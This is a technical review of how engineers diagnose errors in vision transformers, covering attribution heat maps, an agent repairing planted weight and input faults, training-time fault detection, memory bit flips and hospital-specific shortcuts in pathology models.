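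### Results from convolutional networks do not carry over reliably

Engineers often choose an attribution method because it worked on a convolutional network. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested this practice in August 2026 with 13 methods, one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven transformer-based models. They ran every model on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used every method to explain the class the model predicted. The transformer-based models included ViT-B/16 and newer designs such as Swin, which limits attention to local windows, and EfficientViT, which replaces softmax with a linear calculation that takes less compute.

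One test, the Pointing Game, measures how often the highest point of a map lies inside a box around the object. A random point scores about 0.6, because the objects are large and central. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50, 0.93 on ViT-B/16 and 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT. Its variant Grad-CAM++ scored 0.97 on ResNet-50 but only 0.49 on ViT-B/16. The average correlation between the methods' rankings on two different models was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A method's good result on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on a ViT.

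A high score also did not mean that a map closely matched the object. When the researchers measured how much of each map lay within the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 0.60 on any model. Grad-CAM reached 0.56 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.18 for a uniform map.

Both tests measure how well a heat map matches the object's position, so they come closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. Shi and colleagues found that ViTs can use background patches to recognise an object. A faithful map of such a model should highlight some background and would score lower as a result.

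The benchmark tested faithfulness directly with Faithfulness Correlation, which changes random sets of input values and checks whether the output changes most when the map gives those values high scores. The averages for all methods and models lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the scores for individual images typically varied by 0.22 to 0.25. The methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). This does not show that they are equally faithful, because each change affected only 224 values, less than half a per cent of the image, and the researchers used 20 changes per image instead of the software's default of 100. The MRI study removed far more of each image and found clear differences.

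Attribution maps can be stable without being faithful. Kurek and colleagues note that small changes to an image can drastically alter its attribution map, which is a good reason to want stable maps. Rollout was by far the most stable method on ViT-B/16 in the benchmark, but its maps were nearly flat and its Pointing Game score of 0.64 was close to chance.

### HiLRP's criticism and its own claims

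A month later, *HiLRP* compared 14 existing methods on 10 architectures and concluded that none was reliable on every family of ViTs. It shares its lead author and most of its scores with the August benchmark, so it is not independent confirmation. It also proposes a method, HiLRP, which breaks attention and changes of resolution into four basic operations and gives each an LRP rule that preserves relevance.

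Much of the criticism of older methods is justified. Rollout needs a class token and ordinary global attention, so it cannot run on most of the newer designs. AttnLRP has no published rules for several of the operations in these designs. Applying it anyway produced relevance that added up to zero on four models and to 3.08 times the class score on a fifth. Those maps still scored between 0.80 and 0.98 in the Pointing Game, so a map can point at the object even when the calculation behind it has failed.

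The claim that every older method fails somewhere is harder to support. The table summarises the published Pointing Game scores for the eight transformer-based models. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and LIME fits a simple model to the effects of hiding image segments.

| Method | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Plain ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
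| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

HiLRP has the highest mean, as Nishankar and colleagues state. They also claim it has the smallest spread, but LIME's scores vary much less and never fall below 0.80. HiLRP's lowest score is on the plain ViT, where eight of the 14 older methods did better, although they say it is on MobileViT, a hybrid with convolutions. But in the August benchmark, LIME was among the least stable methods and took 1.5 seconds per image.

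The researchers prefer to judge HiLRP by conservation, which means that the relevance assigned to the input adds up to the class score. The rules preserve relevance almost exactly between tokens, but on the five models in the main test, the relevance that reached the pixels added up to only 0.13 to 0.77 of the class score. Even exact conservation would not guarantee faithfulness, because dividing the class score equally among all 196 patches also preserves the total but doesn't show which patches influenced the decision.

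More persuasive evidence comes from comparing the maps with Shapley values, which measure the average change in the score when an image segment is added to a random selection of the others. On the larger EfficientViT, HiLRP's maps had a rank correlation of 0.417 with these values, against 0.077 for Grad-CAM. On Swin and the Pyramid Vision Transformer, the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error. The test used 50 images and did not include a plain ViT or LIME. HiLRP is therefore promising for EfficientViT, where Grad-CAM fails, but there is little reason yet to prefer it on a model like ViT-B/16.

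Even the reason Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT is uncertain. *HiLRP* attributes the failure to the lack of a final spatial feature map. The August benchmark reports that the map exists, with 7 by 7 positions, and attributes the failure to features that are too similar across the image.

### A missed pedestrian

Suppose a ViT outputs "empty road" for a night-time photograph with a pedestrian at the kerb and a bright reflection on the wet asphalt. An engineer diagnosing the error first has to choose which score to explain. A map for "empty road" would probably cover much of the road surface and help little, so the engineer maps the "pedestrian" score instead. Assume that this map is perfectly faithful and keeps negative values, and that it shows almost no relevance for the pedestrian's patches and a strongly negative value for the reflection.

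According to the map, the pedestrian hardly raised the score, and the reflection lowered it. The engineer could test this by painting out the reflection and running the model again. But the map does not show why the model responded this way, and several causes that need different repairs could produce the same map.

| Possible cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The camera software delivers the colour channels in the wrong order | Correct the input processing |
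| Someone damaged the weights when converting the model for the car's computer | Reinstall or reconvert the released model |
| The training images contained few pedestrians near bright reflections | Collect such images and retrain |

Deciding between them requires comparing with the released model or studying the training data and the model's internal features. More precise heat maps would not help, because the missing information is not about location.

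Sometimes a model fails because something is missing from the photograph, and a heat map cannot highlight what isn't there. If nearly all pedestrians in the training images were on zebra crossings, the model may have missed this one because there was no crossing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a model that had learned to use an artificial patch as a shortcut. When the model misclassified a test image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not reveal the shortcut, but tracing the prediction back to regions of the training images did.

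When an object detector misses a pedestrian, there is no detection for a heat map to explain. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tests maps for a transformer-based driving system by masking pixels in the validation images of nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, and measuring the overall detection score. This kind of test can show that the maps are useful on average, but not that the map for a particular missed pedestrian is right.

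### Heat maps as a screening tool

Defenders of attribution maps can accept all this and still use them for screening. An engineer who looks through thousands of maps may notice that a model often relies on a logo, a timestamp or the edge of the image, and can then investigate. Screening only requires a map to suggest where to look, but the maps have to be quick to produce in bulk. Grad-CAM took 26.5 milliseconds per image in the August benchmark, so 10,000 maps would take under five minutes. Occlusion, which slides a grey square across the image and records the change in output, would need about 31 hours.

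There is some direct evidence that screening works. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a smile classifier trained on images with a watermark whose transparency depended on the label. The model learned to use the watermark, and LRP maps clearly highlighted it. The MRI study also supports the idea for ViTs, since removing patches in the order given by the best maps reduced confidence much faster than removing them at random.

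However, the watermark result lacks a control, so the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not used it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained some models on pictures with a watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, others on pictures with the watermark on half of each, and others on pictures with no watermarks. Only the first group of models could use the watermark to tell the animals apart.

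All five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Whether the test picture contained the watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the maps gave to that area, while the type of training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. An engineer screening models with these maps would have raised the same alarm for a model that relied on the watermark and for one trained without it.

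Clark and colleagues used convolutional networks, so the size of the effect in ViTs is unknown. They also ignored the sign of the heat-map scores, which may have hidden some differences between the models. Still, their experiment shows how to check whether a model relies on a suspicious feature, by changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output. On test pictures with the watermark distributed as in training, the models that could use it scored 0.92 on a standard measure of classification (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). When the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, their score fell to 0.79, while the models trained on evenly distributed watermarks scored 0.89 on both sets. This comparison exposed the shortcut, which the heat maps alone could not do.

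## Finding faults in weights, input processing and hardware

Reversed colour channels or damaged weights could have caused the missed pedestrian above. Finding and removing such a fault takes four steps. An engineer first detects that something is wrong, perhaps because the deployed model misses more pedestrians than the released model did in tests. The engineer then locates the part of the system that contains the fault, such as the input processing or one layer's MLP. The third step is to name the fault by stating what happened there, for example that the camera software reverses the colour channels. Finally, the engineer uses that description to work out a repair.

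An engineer may know that a model has lost accuracy without knowing where the fault is, or may find a damaged layer without working out what damaged it.

These faults are hard even to detect because most are silent, meaning that the model still runs and returns plausible outputs. Almost every step in a ViT accepts any array of numbers with the right shape. For example, each layer of ViT-B/16 mixes the outputs of its 12 attention heads with a 768 by 768 matrix. If a conversion tool swaps the rows and columns of this matrix, its shape stays the same and the multiplication still works. Softmax still returns weights that add up to 1, layer normalisation still rescales the tokens, and some class still gets the highest score.

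In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) state that more than a third of attention-specific faults have silent or latent symptoms, about twice the rate in older kinds of neural network. They base this on their earlier study of 555 attention faults from open-source projects.

### An experiment with planted faults

Li and colleagues tested how well diagnosis can work when nobody knows whether a model has a fault. They used ViT-B/16 and three convolutional models: ResNet-50 for classification, DeepLabV3 for labelling every pixel of an image, and Faster R-CNN for detecting objects. They planted the kinds of faults that can occur when moving a model to a new system.

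| Where the fault lies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Input processing | Colour channels reversed, image rotated by 90 degrees, image turned into its negative |
| Stored weights | Rows and columns of a matrix swapped, two adjacent layers exchanged, input channels of a layer shuffled |
| Reading of the outputs | Class numbers shifted by one, box coordinates in the wrong order |

Claude Opus 5.5, a language-model agent that could run code, was asked to diagnose each case. It received the model's weights, a few hundred deployment images and a tool for running the model. It could call the tool at most 50 times, with up to 500 images per call for classification and 200 for the other tasks. It was not allowed to use gradients, the internet or any copy of the original weights. The agent had to submit a verdict, a short diagnosis and an edit, which is a set of numbers to add to the stored weights. In the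 first round, it was told that a fault existed. In later rounds, it was told that there might be no fault, one fault or several, and some models had none.

The agent could not change the image pipeline, so it had to correct input faults through the weights as well. Suppose the pipeline inverts each image, so that a pixel value x arrives as 1 − x, and the released model multiplies this pixel by 0.3. Changing the weight to −0.3 and adding 0.3 to the result gives −0.3(1 − x) + 0.3 = 0.3x, which is what the released model computes from the original pixel.

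Because the researchers planted the faults, they knew how to reverse each one and could score every repair against the sound model. They called the score recovery:

recovery = (s_edit − s_def) / (s_ref − s_def)

Here s_ref is the score of the sound model, s_def is the score of the faulty model, and s_edit is the score after the edit. Both s_def and s_edit are measured on test images that the agent never saw. If a fault lowers accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent and an edit raises it to 76 per cent, recovery is 16/20 = 0.8, which is just enough to count as a repair. Recovery is negative if the edit lowers accuracy further.

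Li and colleagues compared the agent with several methods they had fixed in advance. One, called try-all, ran every script in a repair library, alone and in pairs, and kept the best result. Another fine-tuned the model on the few labelled deployment images.

When the agent knew that a fault existed, it repaired 41 of 42 classification models. The exception was a ViT in which the researchers had shuffled the input channels of one MLP layer. The agent did no better than the scripts on faults that the script library covered, but much better on other faults. For example, when images were rotated by 90 degrees, it restored ViT-B/16 completely, while median recovery was 0.00 for try-all and −0.36 for fine-tuning all weights.

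The next round was harder because the agent was no longer told whether there was a fault, some faults lowered accuracy by only a few points, and some models had two faults. The agent left all six sound models unchanged. Among the faulty models that counted, it repaired 8 of 11 ResNets but only 5 of 12 ViTs. It declared four faulty models sound, all of them ViTs with faults that lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

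A loss of that size is hard to detect in a small sample. If a model is right 75 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy on 500 images has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 points. The agent could not tell from the score alone whether a small fault or an unlucky set of images had lowered it.

### Comparing each layer with a record of normal activity

For ResNet-50 the agent had another source of evidence, the means and variances that batch normalisation stores. They serve as reference statistics, a record of how each layer's activations behave when the model is sound. Li and colleagues give a simple measure of how far layer ℓ has moved away from them:

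dₗ = median over c of |log(v̂ₗ,c / vₗ,c)|

The stored variance of channel c is vₗ,c, and the variance measured on deployment images is v̂ₗ,c. If the stored variance is 1 and the measured variance is 2, the channel's deviation is |log 2| = 0.69. A measured variance of 0.5 gives the same deviation, because the absolute value treats halving and doubling alike. The layer's value is the median of its channels' deviations, so five channels with deviations of 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.10 and 0 give a value of 0.69.

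Suppose four successive layers have the values 0.05, 0.04, 0.69 and 0.41. The engineer should look for the fault at the third layer, the first whose value differs sharply from those before it. The fourth layer may have no fault and deviate only because it receives abnormal input.

The measure can miss some faults. The median hardly changes when a fault affects only a few of many channels. Reversing the sign of all a layer's weights doesn't change the variance of its output, so the measure is 0 at that layer. When the researchers planted this fault in DeepLabV3, the agent found it because the means had the opposite sign from the stored ones.

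ViT-B/16 has no such record, which might explain why all the misses were on that model. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the ViT cases of the blind round twice, once with the agent working as before and once with it also receiving activation statistics for each part of the fault-free model, measured on other images. The table shows the recovery for the three versions of each fault.

| Planted fault | Without reference statistics | With reference statistics |
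|---|---|---|
| Some input channels of an MLP layer shuffled | 0.00, 0.00, 0.68 | 0.91, 0.68, 0.85 |
| Two adjacent layers exchanged | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Negative images and a matrix with rows and columns swapped | 0.92, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Shuffled channels and flipped patch-embedding weights | 0.42, 0.34, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.43 |

Without reference statistics, the agent again missed four faults and repaired 4 of 12 models. With them, it missed none and repaired 8, and the median number of calls fell from 11 to 6. All four additional repairs were of single faults that lowered accuracy only slightly and so were hardest to detect from the score.

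The reference statistics did not help with the last pair of faults. The agent found the shuffled channels and corrected some of the damage, but it never found the flipped weights, with or without the statistics. Once it had dealt with the larger fault, the remaining loss looked like noise. An engineer who finds one fault in a deployed model should therefore check for a second, even if most of the accuracy has come back.

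### Is attention to blame?

The ViT differs from ResNet-50 in more than its normalisation, so the blind round alone could not show that the missing record caused the misses. The repeat is much better evidence because the researchers changed only the information the agent received. With reference statistics, the agent's repair rate on the ViT (8 of 12) was close to its rate on ResNet-50 (8 of 11). In addition, most of the faults it missed in the ViT were in an MLP, where attention was not directly involved.

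Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, does store normalisation statistics, but they don't match its activations. When Li and colleagues replaced them with statistics measured on deployment images, the fault-free detector's average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 to about 0.12. An engineer therefore can't trust the stored statistics to describe normal activity.

The agent repaired only 7 of the 15 faulty versions of this detector and declared 3 fault-free. It repaired none of the three models with flipped convolution filters, although it had repaired this fault every time it occurred alone in ResNet-50 and DeepLabV3. The detector has no attention but showed much the same weakness, which suggests that the missing reference is the cause. However, the researchers did not give the agent correct statistics for the detector, so this part of the explanation remains untested.

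A fault can sometimes leave enough evidence in the weights to be found without reference statistics, but engineers can't count on this. In three DeepLabV3 models, Li and colleagues flipped the filters in six layers and then recalculated all the stored statistics so that they matched the faulty model. They expected the agent to repair at most one model, but it repaired all three. It found that the spatial pattern of the filters in one part of the network was the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. Each repair took 47 or 48 of the 50 calls, most of them to re-estimate the statistics.

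Developers of ViTs should record reference statistics before releasing a model. Storing a mean and a variance for each of the 768 numbers in a token after each of ViT-B/16's 24 updates would take 36,864 numbers, far fewer than the model's 86 million weights. The images used should resemble those the model will process in use, because unfamiliar scenery can also change the activations. A simple detector that Li and colleagues built from the ViT's reference statistics flagged all 12 faulty models, but also one of the three sound ones.

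### Whether the diagnosis needs an agent

The experiment relied on an expensive language model, but a script might have done as well. After the main rounds, Li and colleagues wrote one using everything they had learned about the faults and the agent's solutions. It located suspicious layers with the deviation measure and then tried a list of possible repairs. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, compared with the agent's 33, and did not change the models without faults. An agent therefore adds little for known kinds of fault.

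On five new types of fault, the agent repaired 15 of 15 models and the script repaired 4. But the researchers chose these types because the script did not cover them, and with five more entries in its list of repairs, the script would have matched the agent. The result shows that the agent did not need to know the possible faults in advance, which is useful when an engineer has no ideas left about the cause.

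Neither comparison included a ViT, and the later script locates faults through batch normalisation, so it would need changes to work on a ViT. Li and colleagues gave three other scripts the reference statistics for the ViT, but none repaired any of the 12 faulty models. The one that aligned each part of the network with the reference lowered the accuracy of all three sound models by 1.1 to 1.8 points. The simple detector did better at locating faults, pointing to the right place in four of the six models with a single fault. Scripts could mostly detect a fault in a ViT and often locate it, but the ones tested did not name and reverse it.

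Across the whole experiment, repair depended mainly on whether the agent had correctly diagnosed the fault. A repair followed in 115 of 124 runs with a correct diagnosis, 8 of 25 with a partly correct one, and none of 13 with a wrong one. Most of the planted faults are easy to reverse once identified. Shuffled channels are harder because the engineer also has to work out the original order, which in the convolutional models meant matching 256 channels.

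Some engineers fine-tune a failing model on new data without diagnosing the fault, which can do more harm than the fault itself. Fine-tuning all the weights of the partly shuffled ViT on the 500 labelled images had a median recovery of −5.05, meaning that it reduced accuracy by about five times as much as the fault had. Full fine-tuning also lowered the accuracy of fault-free classifiers by between 1.9 and 13 points.

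These results may not generalise far, because they come from a November 2026 preprint that tested one ViT and one agent model, with three versions of each fault. The planted faults were also probably neater than real damage. An AI coding assistant ran the experiments and judged whether each diagnosis was correct. A second language model agreed with 154 of the 156 judgements it checked, which shows that the criteria were clear but doesn't replace a human check.

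The experiment also excluded the most obvious remedy, which is to compare the suspect model with the original. When the original is available, Li and colleagues recommend starting by comparing the two models' weights and their outputs on the same images. A manufacturer should normally have the original, but an outside investigator may not. To catch input faults, the comparison has to start with the raw camera image, because two models that share a faulty input pipeline will produce matching outputs.

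### Diagnosing faults during training

Jahan and colleagues' system, DEFault++, looks for programming faults while a developer fine-tunes a transformer. They describe a case from a widely used software library, in which a function merged the query, key and value matrices into one for speed but left the old matrices in the program. Fine-tuning then updated the old matrices, which no longer affected the output. The program ran normally and the loss went down, but the model's behaviour did not change.

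DEFault++ is itself a trained neural network. While a transformer is being fine-tuned, DEFault++ collects measurements from each part of it, such as how widely attention is spread or how much a matrix changes at each training step. It combines these with a fault propagation graph, a map derived from the transformer's equations that shows which components can affect which others. For instance, a faulty key matrix changes the attention scores, which change the attention weights, which change the output of the attention step. DEFault++ passes information between connected components three times, so that evidence from one can help interpret evidence from another.

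It then determines whether there is a fault, assigns the fault to a category that mostly corresponds to a component, and picks the most likely root cause within that category. These three levels of diagnosis roughly correspond to detecting, locating and naming the fault. The developer still has to repair it.

To train and test the system, Jahan and colleagues planted faults in seven models and collected 5,556 examples, half of them sound. They scored each level by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall R (the share of actual cases that it finds):

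F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Level of diagnosis | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fault? | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| Which category? | 0.850 | 0.868 |
| Which root cause? | 0.851 | 0.867 |

On encoders, which read a whole text at once, the best older method scored 0.566 for detecting faults. The graph mattered most for choosing a fault's category. The encoder score for that task fell from 0.850 to 0.742 without the graph, and to 0.770 when the graph's connections were randomly rearranged.

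DEFault++ was tested on seven language models from the BERT and GPT-2 families, but not on any vision transformers (ViTs). ViTs have many of the same components, including queries, keys, values, MLPs and residual connections, so the approach could plausibly work on them too. But its fault categories don't cover faults in a camera pipeline, and it would need retraining on examples from ViTs. It also needs measurements from a fine-tuning run, which an engineer doesn't have when a finished model starts to fail in a car.

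Detection precision would be lower where faults are rare. For encoders, precision was 0.801 and recall 0.852 on a test set in which half the examples were faulty, which implies that the system flagged about 21 per cent of the fault-free runs. At that rate, if only 1 in 100 runs had a fault, about 96 per cent of alarms would be false. The test set also left out planted faults whose effect on performance was too small to be statistically clear, so it provides little evidence of how well the system detects small faults like those that the agent missed in ViT-B/16.

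Jahan and colleagues also tried DEFault++ on real faults. They collected 20 from open-source projects and reproduced 11. The system detected 8 of the 11, put all 8 in the right category and found the root cause of 4. One of the three undetected faults caused a crash before the system could take any measurements.

Even a partial diagnosis may help. The researchers asked 21 people to choose repairs for four of these real faults, two with a diagnosis from DEFault++ and two without. They chose correctly 83.3 per cent of the time with the diagnosis and 57.1 per cent without it. For three of the four faults, DEFault++ had identified the right category but the wrong root cause. The study was small, and the participants picked a repair from a description of the problem instead of fixing a program.

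### When a bit flips in memory

A fault can also appear after a correct installation. High-energy particles, such as those in cosmic rays, can flip a bit stored in a chip. Engineers call this a soft error because the memory is undamaged. According to *V-ABFT* (2026), chips have become more susceptible as transistors have shrunk, because it now takes less charge to flip a bit.

The effect depends on which bit flips. A typical 32-bit number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that give a whole number e, and 23 bits for a fraction f:

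w = (−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

A weight of 0.05 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so e is 122. The table shows what happens when one of its bits flips.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit (bit 0) | 0.05, to within 4 billionths |
| Highest fraction bit (bit 22) | 0.034 |
| Highest exponent bit (bit 30) | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Sign bit (bit 31) | −0.05 |

A network with millions of weights can usually tolerate a change from 0.05 to 0.034 in one of them, but a weight of 1.7 × 10³⁷ dominates every sum it enters.

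Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026), in *SENTRY*, measured how often a single flipped bit makes a ViT fail. They used two small models, ViT-Tiny with 5.5 million weights and ViT-Small with 21.7 million. Testing every bit of ViT-Tiny would have taken about 56 years, so they tested a random sample. For a population of N, they calculated the sample size as

n = N t² p(1 − p) / (e²(N − 1) + t² p(1 − p))

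Here e is the acceptable margin of error, t is 2.576 for 99 per cent confidence, and p is a guess at the failure rate. With no prior knowledge of that rate, they set p to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point and N = 5,526,346, the formula gives 16,538 flips. The sample hardly grows with the size of the model, and ViT-Small needed only 16,575 flips.

After each flip, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on a set of images and then restored the weight. They counted a flip as a failure if accuracy fell by more than a set tolerance. In ViT-Tiny, 2.93 per cent of flips caused a failure, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of 2.60 to 3.27. In ViT-Small, 3.18 per cent did. Of the 485 failures in ViT-Tiny, 450 made the model useless.

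Flips in bit 30 caused most of the failures. When the researchers flipped only this bit, ViT-Tiny failed 87 per cent of the time. A random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting bit 30, so this bit alone should produce a failure rate of about 2.7 per cent (0.87/32), nearly the whole observed rate. In ViT-Small, 4,600 flips in the fraction bits caused no failures.

The most vulnerable part of ViT-Tiny was the last layer normalisation, just before the output head. Its learned scale and shift contain only 384 numbers, but 11.1 per cent of flips there caused a failure, compared with at most 4.3 per cent in any of the 12 layers. Bhaduri and colleagues note that each scale value affects every token, and that no later layer can dampen the error. Only about 3 per cent of random flips hit bit 30, so it can't explain the 11.1 per cent rate alone, and flips in other bits must also cause failures there.

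Even these failures can be silent. Only 98 of the 485 failures produced infinite or undefined numbers, which a simple check could catch. In nearly all the rest, the model returned ordinary-looking class scores that were mostly wrong.

The figure of about 3 per cent is the chance of failure once a bit has flipped, and the study doesn't estimate how often bits flip in a deployed system. The sampling also only approximates random particle strikes. The researchers first chose one of the model's weight arrays at random and then a number within it, so a number in a small array was far more likely to be hit than one in a large array. This overrepresents the normalisation layers, which have few numbers and a high failure rate, though the effect on the overall figure is probably modest because bit 30 accounts for most failures throughout the model.

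Many computers also correct the faults that the study simulated. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) explains that memory in modern graphics processors corrects any single flipped bit, so a memory fault must flip at least two bits to get through. The results for ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small therefore apply mainly to small devices that lack error-correcting memory to save power and cost. They also cover only stored weights. A fault in a processor's arithmetic unit corrupts activations, which error-correcting memory does not prevent.

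Little of this is specific to vision transformers, because a flipped exponent bit has the same effect on a weight in any network. Bhaduri and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which ViTs generally lost more accuracy than convolutional networks at the same bit error rate, but their own experiments did not include a convolutional network.

The study proposed error correction for the exponent bits alone and a limit on activation size around the normalisation layers. Both proposals follow from its measurements, but it did not test them. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) likewise found that the lowest bits of a weight hardly affect accuracy in three families of vision transformers, and proposed a protection method that uses no extra memory.

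An operator can also compare a checksum of the weights in memory with one taken at installation. A mismatch means the weights have changed. A soft error doesn't damage the memory itself, so reloading the weights corrects it without anyone finding which bit flipped.

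## Finding learned errors in an intact model

Checksums, reference statistics and comparisons with the original all detect differences between the deployed model and the released one. A learned error is present in both, and nobody has trained a version without it to compare them with.

A repair is also harder to judge without a fault-free model for comparison. Li and colleagues could score each edit against the fault-free model's accuracy, but an engineer correcting a learned error doesn't know what accuracy to expect.

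The engineer has to describe the kind of image on which the model fails, change internal features to show which ones cause the failure, and then correct the model without creating new errors. Published methods can do some of these steps, but an engineer who can describe a failure may still be unable to explain or repair it.

### Shortcuts

Many learned errors come from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task. The watermarks that Clark and colleagues put on pictures of dogs were a shortcut. In medicine, the cue may be the look of a laboratory's images. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible and then scan them, so the colours depend on the staining procedure and the scanner.

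Suppose a developer trains a tumour detector on 1,000 images from two hospitals. Hospital A is a cancer centre that uses a dark stain, and hospital B mostly sees healthy patients and uses a pale one. The model learns to classify every dark image as a tumour. The developer then sells it to hospital C, which also uses a pale stain.

| Hospital | Stain | Images | With tumour | Model reports tumour | Correct answers |
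|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | Dark | 500 | 450 | 500 | 450 (90%) |
| B (training) | Pale | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 (90%) |
| C (new) | Pale | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 (80%) |

The model would also be right about 90 per cent of the time on new test images from hospitals A and B, so they would not reveal the problem. At hospital C the model is still right 80 per cent of the time but misses all 100 tumours. A real model would probably combine the stain with genuine signs of disease and miss only some of the tumours, which would be harder to notice.

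### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Many pathology systems start from a foundation model, a network trained on large collections of tissue images. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and other developers then train small classifiers on these embeddings. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that the more recent pathology foundation models build on the ViT.

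De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them for hospital signatures, traces in the embedding of where a slide came from. They used 2,000 small images of breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach tissue from five medical centres. For each model, they trained simple classifiers to predict the cancer type and the centre from the embedding. They also calculated a robustness index from the 50 images whose embeddings were closest to each image:

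R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

The sums run over every image i and each of its neighbours j. The top counts neighbours with the same cancer type y, and the bottom counts those from the same centre c. If a typical image has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, R is 0.75. A value below 1 means the centre determines which images lie close together more than the disease does.

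| Model | Cancer type predicted correctly | Centre predicted correctly | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |

Of the ten models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, scoring 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lower than Phikon, so newer versions were not always better.

An embedding can contain a hospital signature without any classifier using it, so de Jong and colleagues also traced individual mistakes. They used a classifier that gives an image the most common label among its nearest training images. Suppose the three images nearest to a colon image from centre A are a colon image from centre B and two breast images from centre A. The classifier wrongly labels the colon image "breast" because of the two images from its own centre.

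For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading images came from the same centre in more than 95 per cent of cases. The researchers limited this test to two cancer types with images from all five centres, so about a fifth of the misleading images would have come from the same centre if the centre had no influence.

This is good evidence that the signature causes errors in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives weight to every difference between embeddings. A classifier with trained weights could learn to ignore the centre, but training does not favour this if the centre helps to predict the label, as it did at hospitals A and B.

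Later studies found the problem in newer models too. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues in which none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to do better (correlation 0.69). Standardising stain colours and also correcting the embeddings for the centre did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models with a different measure and got nearly the same order on three benchmarks, which suggests the weakness lies in the models and not in one unusual set of slides.

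Self-attention is unlikely to be the root cause, because any network can learn a cue present in its training images. De Jong and colleagues cite earlier work on how stain colour affects convolutional networks.

### Describing the images on which a model fails

Researchers could look for hospital signatures because they suspected the cue and knew where each slide came from. More often, an engineer has a collection of failures and doesn't know what they have in common. Suppose a detector misses 400 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 4 per cent. If 200 of the 10,000 were on wet roads at night and the detector missed 80 of them, it missed 40 per cent of that group and 3.3 per cent of everyone else. The engineer can't see this difference in the overall figure, and can calculate it only after thinking to count wet roads at night separately.

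Domino, a method from 2022, automatically searched for groups of similar images on which a model made similar mistakes. It used a network trained on images and captions to place images and phrases in a common space, looked for these groups as clusters in that space, and described each cluster with a nearby phrase. The phrase is only a hypothesis about the cause, because a cluster described as "wet road" may contain failures due to darkness. A method like this can only find groups that are present in the image collection it searches.

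Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*. Some methods collect failures first and then rely on people or language models to cluster them, and these annotators' biases can hide the true cause. Their system, Revelio, starts with the description and generates images to match it. They tested it on vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a written question and answer in words.

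For driving, the researchers defined 30 concepts, such as a cyclist, a red light or fog. A simulator produced varied scenes containing a given set of concepts, and the model had to choose between an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. Fixed rules determined the correct answer. A set of concepts counted as a failure mode if the model was wrong at least 60 per cent of the time.

Thirty concepts allow about a billion combinations, and the researchers limited each search to 1,000 answers, enough to test 200 sets with five images each. One of their two search methods starts with single concepts, keeps the five most promising sets, adds another concept to each and repeats. It ranks a set C by

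V(C) = failure rate − λ × (greatest similarity to a set already chosen)

where the similarity of two sets is the number of concepts they share divided by the number of different concepts in both, and λ sets how much variety counts. The sets {cyclist, rain} and {cyclist, fog} share one concept out of three. If the first is already chosen, the second has a failure rate of 0.8 and λ is 0.3, its value is 0.8 − 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7. The other method uses half of the budget in this way, then fits a statistical model that predicts the failure rates of untested sets and helps choose which to try next.

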